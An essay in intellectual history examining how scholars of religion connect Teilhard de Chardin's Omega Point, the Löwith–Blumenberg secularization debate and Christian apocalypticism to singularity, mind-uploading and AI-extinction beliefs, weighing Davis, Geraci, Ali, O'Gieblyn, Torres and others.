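# Teilhard de Chardin in religious-studies critiques of AI and the singularity

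## Teilhard's Omega Point and the idea of a secularized end of the world

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who believed that evolution is heading toward the Omega Point, a supreme personal centre of consciousness that he identified with Christ. Scholars of religion often mention him when they write about artificial intelligence. Some argue that hopes and fears about superintelligent machines are a retelling of the Christian story of the end of the world. Teilhard seems the obvious link between the two because he fitted Christ, evolution and electronic computers into one system. The writer Erik Davis reads him roughly this way, and the religion scholar Robert Geraci calls these beliefs about machines "Apocalyptic AI".

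Whether the link holds depends partly on what Teilhard thought and partly on an older dispute among philosophers over whether modern people got their belief in progress from Christianity.

### A priest his order would not let publish

Teilhard became a priest in 1911 and carried stretchers in the First World War. In *Teilhard de Chardin and the Concept of Purpose*, Potter counts the war among the reasons Teilhard could never ignore people's need for spiritual support, and adds that Teilhard felt no obligation to limit himself to science. He took his doctorate in 1922 and left for China a year later, staying until 1946, according to a University of Hamburg biography. In 1929 he helped discover the "Peking Man" fossils.

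Teilhard's Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish his speculative writings. According to the biographical note in his best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, this was because his theology conflicted with Catholic doctrine. The trouble began in the 1920s with a private paper in which he tried to rethink original sin in light of evolution. Original sin is the doctrine that all people inherit the consequences of Adam's fall. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* between 1938 and 1940. It came out in 1955, after his death, and became a bestseller in France.

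Despite the ban, a journal in Louvain printed Teilhard de Chardin's essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* in January 1947. The essay sets out most of his system as if it were plain biology. In an accompanying note, Pierre Charles, a fellow Jesuit, assured readers that the essay "makes no claim to replace or to exclude" the theological account of human destiny. Vidal (2021), in the line-by-line commentary *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, interprets the note as protection against religious critics. That seems right, since Teilhard mentions God only once in the essay, near the end, and the word "Omega" appears only in Charles's note.

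### From atoms to Omega

Teilhard's system starts with the claim that every particle of matter has a trace of consciousness. In a talk in Paris the same month, *The Place of Technology in a General Biology of Mankind*, Teilhard de Chardin (1947) compared this to a piece of iron, which glows red at 500°C but gives off radiation before it glows. He thought consciousness was too faint to notice in simple things and became visible as matter grew more complex, barely in a virus of about a million atoms, plainly in an animal, and most of all in the human brain. He called this the law of complexity and consciousness. In *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group*, Teilhard de Chardin (1951) ranked it with gravitation and entropy as a basic tendency of the universe, and used the growth of nervous systems to measure how far it had gone.

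Evolution then crosses a threshold that Teilhard called "reflection", when the mind turns on itself and a human being not only knows things, as an animal does, but knows that it knows. He accepted that an ordinary genetic mutation produced this change, but he was impressed that such a small cause led to a species that covered the planet.

Reflection also changes the direction of evolution. Other lineages fan out into separate species. Human groups split too, but their members can talk, trade, intermarry and learn from one another, and on a round planet with no empty land left they have to live ever closer together. The branches therefore converge and form the noosphere (from the Greek for mind), a layer of linked human thought over the living Earth. Teilhard meant this more literally than most readers expect. He described the noosphere as having organs, including a system of heredity made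 up of schools, libraries and laws, which store far more than chromosomes could.

Teilhard de Chardin argued that if humanity keeps folding in on itself, the process must end at a single focal point where humanity as a whole reflects on itself. "Every cone has an apex," he wrote, though reaching this one "may yet take several million years". He reasoned that reflective beings foresee death and will not go on working for a future they believe will come to nothing. The more humanity achieves, the less it can bear the thought of losing everything when its star burns out. Consciousness must therefore break out of space and time towards an "ultra-center" that keeps whatever is irreplaceable in the world. At this point, he said, biology runs into the problem of God. Elsewhere he called this centre Omega, and his faith led him to identify it with God. Christianity teaches that God entered the world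 in Christ and also stands beyond it, and Teilhard thought this teaching made Christianity fit to become "the religion of progress".

Some of these steps are much stronger than others. People have formed a planetary network, and Teilhard saw this earlier than most. But he also believed in orthogenesis, the idea that a built-in drive steers evolution along set lines. Vidal, a sympathetic reader, calls this idea outdated and a real problem for anyone updating Teilhard's system. Vidal also points out that the Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky had his own version of the noosphere, the thinking layer around the Earth, within a thoroughly secular and materialist worldview. A later writer can therefore use the concept without accepting any of Teilhard's theology.

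The last step is the weakest. People may well need hope in order to act, but that doesn't show that what they hope for will happen. Teilhard de Chardin half conceded this in 1951, when he admitted that he could not prove the point by argument and instead reported that he would feel "physically asphyxiated" in a universe without an exit.

### What he wrote about computers

The 1947 essay appeared a year after the American public first heard of ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers. In it, Teilhard wrote of "astonishing electronic computers" that handle hundreds of thousands of signals a second. He said they spare people tedious work and will also transform research by speeding up thought. He listed them with radio, television and the electron microscope as parts of a brain that the noosphere was growing.

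Teilhard de Chardin was optimistic about the unemployment of tens of millions of people replaced by machines, which economists considered a disaster. He thought it freed their minds, just as automatic digestion frees a person to think. He called finding them new places in the machine "a biological absurdity" and thought they should do research, which he expected to become humanity's main occupation. Four years later he noted that machines were beginning to take over mental as well as physical work, and mentioned cybernetics, then a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. He also expected biologists to gain control of what drives human development and begin an era of "self-evolution".

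No computer in these passages thinks for itself or overtakes the people who built it. When Teilhard calls the noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine", he means that humanity thinks with the help of computers. He also distrusted organization for its own sake. In the Paris talk, he warned that a society that relied entirely on organization and treated consciousness as secondary would be heading for total death.

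### The end, and the end soon

*Eschatology* is teaching about what finally becomes of each person and of the world. Every form of Christianity has one. *Apocalypticism* is a kind of eschatology, the belief that a corrupt present world will soon give way completely to a perfect one, as in the Book of Revelation. A Christian who believes in a last judgment at some unknown date has an eschatology, while a preacher who says the judgment is coming in the spring is also an apocalypticist.

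By this test, Teilhard has an eschatology but very little apocalypticism. The end he describes is millions of years away, and it completes the present world instead of destroying it. The only apocalyptic element is the break at the very end, when consciousness leaves space and time.

The *singularity* is the predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in 1993 and expected the event within decades. Teilhard de Chardin similarly described the end of human evolution as a critical point beyond which "we would be unable to distinguish anything as a phenomenon". The philosophical debate about progress helps in interpreting this likeness, because the philosophers involved were considering a likeness of the same kind.

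### Löwith and Blumenberg on where progress came from

The claim that modern people rely on a *secularized eschatology*, a non-religious account of the future whose shape comes from Christian teaching about the end, owes most to the German philosopher Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* (1949). Löwith also made the case in a short paper, *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*. He argued that the Greeks thought history moves in cycles, in which states grow and decay as living things do, and that a wise man expects this. When the Roman general Scipio destroyed Carthage, he remarked that Rome's turn would come, and the historian Polybius thought it would be hard to find a more statesmanlike saying. Jews and Christians, unlike the Greeks and Romans, asked what history as a whole was for, because they believed God was directing it toward a promised future, and they read the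 past as preparation for that future.

Löwith argued that modern believers in progress gave up God but kept the idea that history has a direction. His best example is Voltaire, who wrote his *Essay on the Manners and Mind of Nations* (1756) with Bishop Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681) constantly in mind. Bossuet had told the history of the world under divine providence from the creation to Charlemagne. Voltaire continued it from Charlemagne, replacing providence with human reason. Löwith concluded that "we are still Jews and Christians," however little we think of ourselves that way.

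This became almost common knowledge in Germany, and imitators found secularized theology everywhere. One of them explained the university examination as a secularized Last Judgment. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, Hans Blumenberg (1983) objected that such claims had become far too easy to make. He argued that calling B a secularized A is like making an accusation of theft, on the model of the princes who seized church lands in 1803. The accuser should be able to identify the stolen property, show that the church originally owned it, and show that somebody took it.

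Blumenberg thought nobody could do this for progress. In Christian eschatology, something breaks into history from outside and stops it, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing. By the time the idea of progress appeared, most believers dreaded the end more than they hoped for it, and it is hard to see how dread of judgment turned into confidence in science. Blumenberg proposed that the idea came instead from generalizing more specific experiences. Astronomers had learned that observations gathered over centuries gave better results than any one lifetime could, scientists who broke with Aristotle had gained new knowledge, and writers in seventeenth-century France were arguing over whether the moderns could equal the ancients.

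Löwith fairly replied that the Greeks had astronomers too and never came up with a philosophy of history. Blumenberg's answer, the most useful idea in the dispute, is that Christianity had taught people to expect an account of history as a whole. When thinkers stopped believing the Christian account, they still felt they owed an answer to the question, so they stretched a modest idea (things can get better if we work at it) into a grand one (history must end well). Blumenberg called this "reoccupation". A new answer to the same question takes the old one's place, and superficially looks like a secular version of it.

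He also saw a moral danger in the idea that history will reach a final goal by itself, because people who think they know the goal will feel entitled to use everyone else as a means to it. The idea of endless progress has its disappointments, but people can't use it to justify treating others this way, because it has no final goal.

The debate over Löwith's secularization thesis has continued. Detlaf's *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, for example, defends Löwith against the charge that he treated Christian ideas as a fixed substance that passes unchanged through history. Voltaire's case supports both sides, because he took from Bossuet the task of telling the whole story of mankind, but the story he told was his own.

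### Descent and resemblance

Arguments of this kind tend to conflate the claim that one idea descends from another with the claim that the two have a similar structure. As a palaeontologist, Teilhard would have known the difference. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper don't look much alike, but both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor, whereas the wings of bats and butterflies serve the same function but evolved separately.

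A careful comparison is enough to show that two ideas resemble each other. Showing that one descends from the other requires evidence of who read whom and what the later writer took, and some sign that the later writer would have thought differently without it. A strong resemblance is a good reason to look for that evidence but can't replace it, since two people may have drawn separately on the same older source. Blumenberg would add that they may have inherited the same question and answered it independently.

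Teilhard's debt to Christianity is explicit. He was a priest, and he identified the Omega Point with Christ. This makes him an odd example of secularized eschatology, because he never secularized his own. If writers on the singularity got their picture of the future from him, then somebody removed Christ from it, and it should be possible to identify who.

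## Davis and Geraci on the religious roots of AI hopes

Erik Davis and Robert Geraci both trace hopes for intelligent machines back to religion. Teilhard is central to Davis's account, whereas Geraci links modern robotics directly to ancient scripture. Davis wrote about music, television and technology for the *Village Voice* in the early 1990s and kept finding magic and mysticism in the new computer culture. He turned his notes into *TechGnosis* (1998), a history of the religious ideas people have attached to their machines. Geraci came to the subject some years later by reading books by roboticists.

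### Davis's Omega network

Ten years after the book, Davis reworked its passage on Teilhard for a French art magazine. In *The Omega Network* (2008), he presents Teilhard as a Christian who refused to set humanity against nature. Teilhard proclaimed "the spiritual value of matter" and thought art, gadgets and religions were all part of the planet's evolution. If consciousness grows as matter becomes more organized, a technology that links minds is a further step in evolution. Teilhard expected machines to help produce more machines until they interlocked in "a single, vast, organized mechanism". Davis credits him with seeing the outline of a worldwide computer network when few engineers were thinking about one.

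Davis then says that the Omega Point "clearly foreshadows" the singularity. He is impressed by Teilhard's attempt to join mystical theology to evolutionary materialism. The wish to escape the world usually conflicts with the wish to master it through technology, but in Teilhard's system people reach God by developing matter as far as possible.

"Foreshadows" means only that Teilhard had a similar idea earlier, and Davis doesn't name any singularity writer who read him. Davis also doesn't use the similarity to debunk the singularity. He grants that there are "compelling technological and even scientific reasons" to expect something like it. But he makes Teilhard sound more modern than he was by describing his view of evolution as generally Darwinian, since Darwin's theory has no place for the built-in drive that Teilhard believed in.

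At least part of the essay dates from 2008 rather than 1998. The passage on Google, Flickr and GPS devices looks back over "the last ten years", so it belongs to 2008, as does a passage recalling what Davis had said in the book. Nothing in the wording dates the sentence about the singularity or the complaint about privacy, and 2008 is the safer date for both.

In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), the computing lecturer Syed Mustafa Ali quotes what Davis's 1998 book says about Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit. Davis thought Joachim had prepared the way for modern ideas of progress, and he saw the age of the Spirit return in postwar visions of an information age. He could therefore already link Christian prophecy to computers without Teilhard. In *Techgnosis Afterword* (2015), he still mentioned "Teilhard's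 apocalyptic Omega Point", next to the end of history imagined by the psychedelic writer Terence McKenna.

Davis was less optimistic than Teilhard about joining minds together. Real networks connect people partly by monitoring them, and what Teilhard saw as communion seemed to Davis to come with "the evaporation of privacy". He adopted the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that printed books had produced a kind of person who feels himself to be the author of his own thoughts and the subject of a single life story. Davis thought people were losing this sense of self online, where software increasingly anticipates and steers what they do.

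Catholic theologians had faced a version of this problem in explaining how souls could join the mystical body of Christ and still remain themselves. Teilhard answered that Omega preserves them because it is personal. Davis suspected that this theology was too "arcane and parochial" to help many people. He looked instead to laws, institutions and a deliberate effort by each person to tell their own story, though he also wondered whether the urge to protect the self was just paranoia. His worry doesn't depend on Omega, since people can lose their privacy to a network that isn't developing toward any endpoint.

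### Geraci's pattern

Geraci told the theologian Ilia Delio that he had planned a dissertation on religion, science and art, and chose robots as his science because everybody likes robots. They spoke in a 2026 episode of the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*, "Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci". When he started reading roboticists, he found them discussing immortality and the resurrection of the dead. He later asked to talk with Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose books began the genre, but Moravec replied that he was too busy making it happen.

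In the article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci listed three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He expanded the argument into a book in 2010. People still start from the article, as Thelot (2026) does in *The AI Apocalypse*.

His ancient sources include 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, two Jewish works written after the Romans destroyed the Jerusalem Temple, as well as 1 Enoch, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, summarizes the beliefs they share. Good people suffer because evil forces have power over the world. God will soon defeat these forces and establish a perfect kingdom. Because sin has tainted human beings, they will receive glorified, angelic bodies to live in it. God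 has planned all of this, so it is bound to happen.

Geraci finds the same story in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The story begins with a dualism of mind and body, in which the mind is valuable and the body holds it back. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, a later summary by Geraci and Robinson (2019), adds the matching pairs of machine and biology, and software and hardware. Alienation follows from the dualism. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about death.

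Moravec expected the new world to arrive in two stages. First, robots would do the work while people lived in a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Then machine minds would spread through the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil called the universe "waking up". Geraci and Robinson compare these stages to the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth and the New Jerusalem that follows.

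To live in this world, people would get new bodies by *mind uploading*, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person is a pattern in the brain, so a good enough copy of it would be that person. An uploaded mind might first have a robot body and later only a virtual one. By the same reasoning, a powerful enough computer could bring back the dead by simulating them.

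The last part of the pattern is the belief that this future is inevitable. Kurzweil replaces God's plan with a "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggested that the laws of physics might make superintelligent machines inevitable. Geraci acknowledges that not everybody in the genre accepts the whole story. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

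The parallels are real, but they depend on describing both sides rather abstractly. In 4 Ezra, Ezra protests the injustice of God letting wicked nations crush his people, whereas Moravec complains that brains are slow and wear out. Geraci's list also omits judgment, even though Revelation describes at length who will be damned.

Geraci says the predictions matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect what people fund and expect. He calls them religious in the sense used by the historian David Chidester, whose definition doesn't require a god. Chidester defined religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman.

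### Readers, roboticists and Japan

Geraci goes beyond noting a resemblance and says that beliefs in superintelligence and uploading are "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He told Delio that Christian thought permeates American public life, so even engineers who had rejected religion absorbed it.

Most of Geraci's evidence, however, is about how far the beliefs have spread. In a survey he promoted through robots.net and elsewhere, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, usually by Moravec or Kurzweil. The survey shows that people read the books, but not that they believed them or that Moravec got his ideas from Christianity.

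Geraci also spent time at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. Many of the older faculty knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. But many people there said they had never discussed his or Kurzweil's claims before Geraci asked, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. If the apocalyptic story drove robotics research, one would expect people at Moravec's old institute to discuss it. Geraci himself says that Western robotics, for the most part, "does not and cannot depend upon" apocalyptic promises.

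Geraci has better evidence of public influence. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and a 2007 congressional report discussed the singularity. Singularity University, which was on a NASA campus and taught from Kurzweil's books, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. Some of Geraci's other examples are weaker. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity in 2008, but most of the contributors thought the event was far off or impossible. Geraci still counts the report as a sign of influence because the editors thought the subject deserved one.

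The comparison with Japan comes closest to testing the causal claim. If religion shapes what people expect of robots, a country with different religions should have different expectations. None of the Japanese people described below expected to escape their bodies by moving into a machine. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, a spiritual power called *kami* can be present in manufactured things as well as in rocks and trees. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots. In 1928 some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. The roboticist Masahiro Mori said that robots have the Buddha-nature, though Geraci warns that this means less than it seems to, since in Mori's Buddhism everything has it.

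That fits Geraci's view and shows that people can tell other stories about robots besides the apocalyptic one. But Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, including its postwar industrial policy, and two countries aren't enough to separate the causes. The examples are also mostly about how people welcomed robots, so they do little to explain why Moravec wanted to upload his mind.

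The 2010 article doesn't mention Teilhard in its text or notes. Geraci and Robinson name the engineer Vannevar Bush and the mathematicians I. J. Good and Stanislaw Ulam as early sources of the movement, but not Teilhard. In the 2026 conversation, Delio brought him up, citing his idea that human beings are the universe waking up to itself, which is very close to the phrase of Kurzweil's that Geraci has quoted for years. Geraci responded with a point about whether human activity is natural and didn't mention Teilhard. In the second part, *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, Delio proposed a global mind and a global heart, calling this "my Teilhardian thing", and Geraci answered by talking about practical goals that people share.

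His argument doesn't depend on any influence from Teilhard, since American engineers could have absorbed apocalyptic ideas from the culture around them.

### Teilhard and Kurzweil against the pattern

Geraci drew the pattern partly from Kurzweil's books, so Kurzweil fits it. Teilhard is a better test. He was a believing Christian, and an essay in *Cabinet* (2017) finds an "almost exact overlap" between his vision of the future and Kurzweil's. If the pattern identifies a Christian inheritance in general, Teilhard should fit it at least as well as Kurzweil does.

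Teilhard is much less of a dualist than Kurzweil. Kurzweil calls the matter of the universe "dumb" until intelligence transforms it, and he thinks a mind can leave its body because the mind is only a pattern. For Teilhard, mind grows with the complexity of matter, so it makes little sense to treat the body as an obstacle. He sounds like a dualist only when he describes the very end, when consciousness leaves space and time. Davis stresses this moment and describes the cosmos collapsing into "absolute spirit", but it comes after a very long history in which matter and spirit develop together.

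Teilhard does show a kind of alienation, but he dreaded a universe with no way out, while Kurzweil is frustrated with his own brain. Because Teilhard believed there was a way out, he could feel at home in the world in the meantime. Both men refuse to accept death as final, but so do many people who have no interest in the apocalypse.

Teilhard and the ancient writers also both expected a new world to come in two stages. For Teilhard, the noosphere first unites humanity on Earth and then reaches Omega. But the ancient writers expected God to act soon, while Teilhard thought in millions of years. Kurzweil expects the singularity within decades, so his timing is much closer to theirs than to Teilhard's.

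Teilhard's account of Omega doesn't include the new bodies, and he didn't think anyone would escape death by changing bodies. In his account, consciousness survives by joining Omega. Kurzweil's uploaded people survive as copies, and their future is more individual because each copy continues one particular life.

*Cabinet* is right that Teilhard and Kurzweil both describe development as inexorable and ending in a cosmic consciousness. Teilhard drew this conclusion from the shape of a cone, and Kurzweil draws it by extending a curve. But for Teilhard, reaching that end depends on people keeping their hope in the future, a condition Kurzweil's law doesn't include.

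Teilhard's and Kurzweil's stories therefore overlap mostly in their direction, from matter to mind to a conscious universe. On bodies, survival and timing, Kurzweil is closer to the Book of Revelation than Teilhard is. So Geraci's pattern is specific to apocalyptic Christianity, which has long been strong among American Protestants and to which Teilhard owed much less.

### Ali's objection

Ali accepts many of Geraci's parallels but asks whose religion they describe. In his 2010 book, Geraci wrote that Apocalyptic AI reflects "many of our traditionally religious concerns". Ali thinks that by writing "our", Geraci treats a Western experience as everyone's. He points out that Geraci lists ethnicity among the things a study of this kind should connect, but that Geraci then says he won't pursue most of them. Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted.

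Ali thinks this affects the pattern itself, particularly the part about purified bodies. Geraci had described uploading as a move toward a body purified of its humanness. Ali replies that skin is one of the main things people use to assign race, so an account of leaving the body behind should ask what happens to race. He adds that most people in the movement are white Western men, which Geraci missed even though he noticed that American and European researchers share an apocalyptic outlook. Geraci also quotes Chidester's definition of religion, which mentions the subhuman, without discussing how Europeans used that category for the people they colonized.

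Ali also wants Islam included in this history. Geraci discusses the Islamic world as a source of ideas about alchemy and artificial people, but medieval Christians often cast it as the enemy in their accounts of the end times. Joachim of Fiore, whom Davis places among the ancestors of the information age, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus held Joachim's views and hoped to liberate Jerusalem.

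Ali uses "White Crisis" for periods when white people feel that others are challenging their dominance, and he suggests that Apocalyptic AI is a strategy for keeping that dominance. Colonizers once divided humans from subhumans, and he thinks the new division will be between transhumans, who will mostly be white, and everyone else, who will be merely human. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), he goes further and proposes that AI itself should be understood as white supremacy, with the machine taking the place above the law that once belonged to God.

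Ali's criticism of what Geraci left out is sound, but he doesn't supply the evidence his bigger claim needs. A count of who belongs to the movement can't show that racial fear brought them there, and Moravec could have inherited Joachim's hope for a new age without inheriting his view of Saladin. Ali also hedges, saying that the strategy may be "merely rhetorical" and that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism without being its only cause. These qualifications make his claim more reasonable but harder to test.

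Geraci and Robinson called Ali's article a "powerful remonstrance" and agreed that Geraci's analysis had missed the history and politics of race and colonialism. In a later article, *Religion among Robots*, Geraci wrote that the study of religion began as a tool of empire, though his concern there was how people might treat intelligent machines. In 2026 he told Delio that people should imagine a good future for everybody and not only for those "whose skin is like mine". But he disagreed when she blamed Western individualism for the misuse of technology. He cited the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan on the clearing of forests in China, and said he feared that people from any culture would give up good values for a salary of $400,000 a year.

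## Later critics on the singularity and AI risk as Christian eschatology

After Geraci, critics could take it as given that books about mind uploading sound religious. They disagreed about which religious ideas had shaped the books, how those ideas got there, and whether their influence should make readers trust the forecasts less. At first, most of these critics wrote about the promise of a singularity. More recent critics have applied the argument to warnings that AI could kill everyone.

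### Religion without revelation

*Transhumanism* is the view that technology can and should carry people beyond their present physical and mental limits. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism, accepts Geraci's pattern but applies it to only part of the movement. Some transhumanists want to improve people now with drugs, implants and genetic changes, which she calls straightforwardly secular. Others hope for immortality inside computers, and she finds those hopes "saturated with religious themes".

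She traces the movement to the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, thirty years after publishing *Religion without Revelation*. Huxley wanted people to take charge of their own evolution. He rejected supernatural explanations but still wrote about "destiny" and "the sacred". He was also a committed eugenicist. His friends J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, both communists, had similar hopes for science.

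Tirosh-Samuelson borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's comparison of Kurzweil with Hegel, who had studied at a Lutheran seminary. Hegel thought of history as spirit coming to know itself through human beings, which Zimmerman reads as a philosophical version of the Christian belief that God became man. In Kurzweil's version, evolution takes the place of spirit. Tirosh-Samuelson also compares Kurzweil, who has speculated about bringing back his own father, to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted humanity to raise all its dead by scientific means. She grants that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology.

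She mentions Teilhard once, calling Huxley's vision "remarkably similar" to his. The comparison illustrates a point about Huxley, and her argument does not depend on it.

Her conclusion that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures" depends on a loose definition. The features she says it shares with religions include a concern with ending poverty and sickness and a belief that the future will be better than the past, which most political parties also have. Löwith and Blumenberg disagreed about whether belief in progress is religious in origin, so she can't count it as religious without argument. She is more convincing when she says that transhumanists and believers both want to transcend human limits but use different methods, since this at least explains why the two groups might compete for followers.

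### Six epochs

Chris Wiley's whole argument in *Theologies of Information* (2017), an essay in *Cabinet*, depends on Teilhard. Wiley found an "almost exact overlap" between the futures Teilhard and Kurzweil envisioned, mainly because both men divided the history of the universe into six stages.

| Stage | Kurzweil | Teilhard, as Wiley lists him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics and chemistry | The Earth |
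| 2 | Biology | Life |
| 3 | Brains | Brains |
| 4 | Technology | Humankind |
| 5 | The singularity | The noosphere |
| 6 | The universe "wakes up" | Cosmic consciousness, or Christ |

Anyone who accepts modern science would put the first three stages in roughly this order, so the shared order can't show that Kurzweil took anything from Teilhard. The fifth stages don't match well. Wiley says that for Teilhard the noosphere began with human consciousness, so it has been growing since prehistory, whereas Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045. The real likeness is in the last stage. Even there, Teilhard's universe reaches God, while Kurzweil says that the awakened universe will come ever closer to having God's attributes but "never quite reaches this ideal".

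Wiley also points out that *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions Teilhard in six hundred pages, although *Wired* magazine and Davis's *TechGnosis* had made him fashionable among technologists in the 1990s. Wiley finds the omission "telling", but Kurzweil would have left Teilhard out whether he was hiding Teilhard's influence or had not been influenced by him. Wiley then weakens the case for that influence by saying that the hope of becoming godlike through knowledge also underlay Enlightenment thought. If so, Kurzweil could have picked up the idea almost anywhere.

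### From Bible school to Kurzweil

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn describes believing first in the Christian future and then in the transhumanist one in *God in the Machine* (2017), a *Guardian* essay that the Oxford Martin School republished. Her Bible school taught that God had divided history into stages and that the present one, the "Dispensation of Grace", would end with Christ's return. She lost her faith, and a few years later, in 2006, a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In it she again found a history divided into stages, with redemption at the end. She eventually began searching her old study Bible for signs of the "cybernetic revolution".

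O'Gieblyn calls transhumanist theories "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology" and, unlike Tirosh-Samuelson, proposes a line of descent. It starts with medieval alchemists who hoped to bring about the resurrection of the body themselves, and continues through Fedorov to Teilhard. In her account, Huxley then expanded on the ideas of Teilhard, his close friend, but left out the religion, and he called the result "Transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture.

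Huxley didn't need Teilhard to give him the idea of a religion based on evolution, since he published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927, more than ten years before Teilhard began *The Phenomenon of Man*. The passage O'Gieblyn quotes from Huxley's lecture is about humanity overcoming its limitations and does not mention machines or an end of history. She also describes the Omega Point as an "intelligence explosion", a phrase I. J. Good introduced in 1965 for machines that design ever better machines. Teilhard did not expect this, and the phrase makes him sound more like Kurzweil than he was.

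O'Gieblyn's most interesting evidence is that transhumanists have the same arguments that early Christians had. Some early Christians thought only the soul would survive death, while others insisted that resurrection had to include the body. Transhumanists similarly disagree over whether to upload the mind or freeze the body and revive it later. O'Gieblyn thinks they inherited the problem along with the eschatology. But anyone who promises life after death has to explain what survives, even if they know nothing of early Christianity, and Blumenberg would say that the two groups share that question.

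O'Gieblyn relies on Teilhard to trace the line of descent, but not to compare Kurzweil with her Bible school.

The Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot (2024), in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, follows her history closely, from the alchemists to Huxley, and mentions Teilhard in one sentence, as an antecedent. His own objection is about what a person is and does not depend on where transhumanists got their ideas. He follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that human beings are bodily by nature, so a digital copy of a dead man would be a replica and the man would still be dead. He thinks the wish to become more than human is good, but that only divine grace can satisfy it, through what theologians call theosis, or sharing in God's life.

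Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, replies in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024) that Baggot criticizes one part of transhumanism as if it were the whole. He complains that Baggot mentions Fedorov and Teilhard, who were "arguably proto-Transhumanists", but leaves out today's Mormon and Christian transhumanists. Tirosh-Samuelson had already discussed the Mormon Transhumanist Association twelve years earlier. Cannon otherwise agrees with much of the article. He thinks that many secular transhumanists are religious without recognizing it and that some of them undervalue the body, and he is even more enthusiastic about theosis than Baggot is.

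Teilhard is only an example in this exchange, but Cannon's reply matters for the wider argument. These transhumanists are pleased when a critic uncovers their movement's religious roots, although such critics usually expect a movement's members to be embarrassed. The host of the Christian Transhumanist Podcast invited O'Gieblyn onto the show in 2017, and the notes to the episode, *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism*, praise both transhumanism and Christianity for embracing "history's dramatic significance".

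### Doom in place of paradise

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those whom opponents call "doomers", argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Accelerationists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen think this is very unlikely and want companies to develop AI quickly.

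The philosopher Émile Torres thinks both camps belong to the same religion. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as varieties of transhumanism. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give priority to people who might live in the far future.

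*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Gebru and Torres (2024), is mainly about eugenics. They argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any kind of intellectual work, come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can work out safety procedures for those.

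In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), an article for the website Truthdig, Torres argues that some twentieth-century atheists invented a "secular religion" because they missed the meaning and hope that religion provides. Torres writes that its heaven is a future civilization among the stars, and that people who die too soon can have their bodies frozen and hope for resurrection. AGI will be its God if things go well and its demon if they don't. In *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres told Religion News Service that the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists is a family dispute.

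Torres argues persuasively that, at least for longtermists, the fear of extinction depends closely on the hope for a vast future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations. For someone who takes that number seriously, extinction is terrible mostly because those people would never exist. Torres worries that almost anything would seem justified to protect so large a future. Blumenberg had the same fear about belief in a final goal of history.

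Torres cites Yudkowsky, who was willing to risk nuclear war to prevent AGI. But anyone who is sure that AGI would kill all eight billion people now alive could accept the same risk without believing in a future heaven or counting future people.

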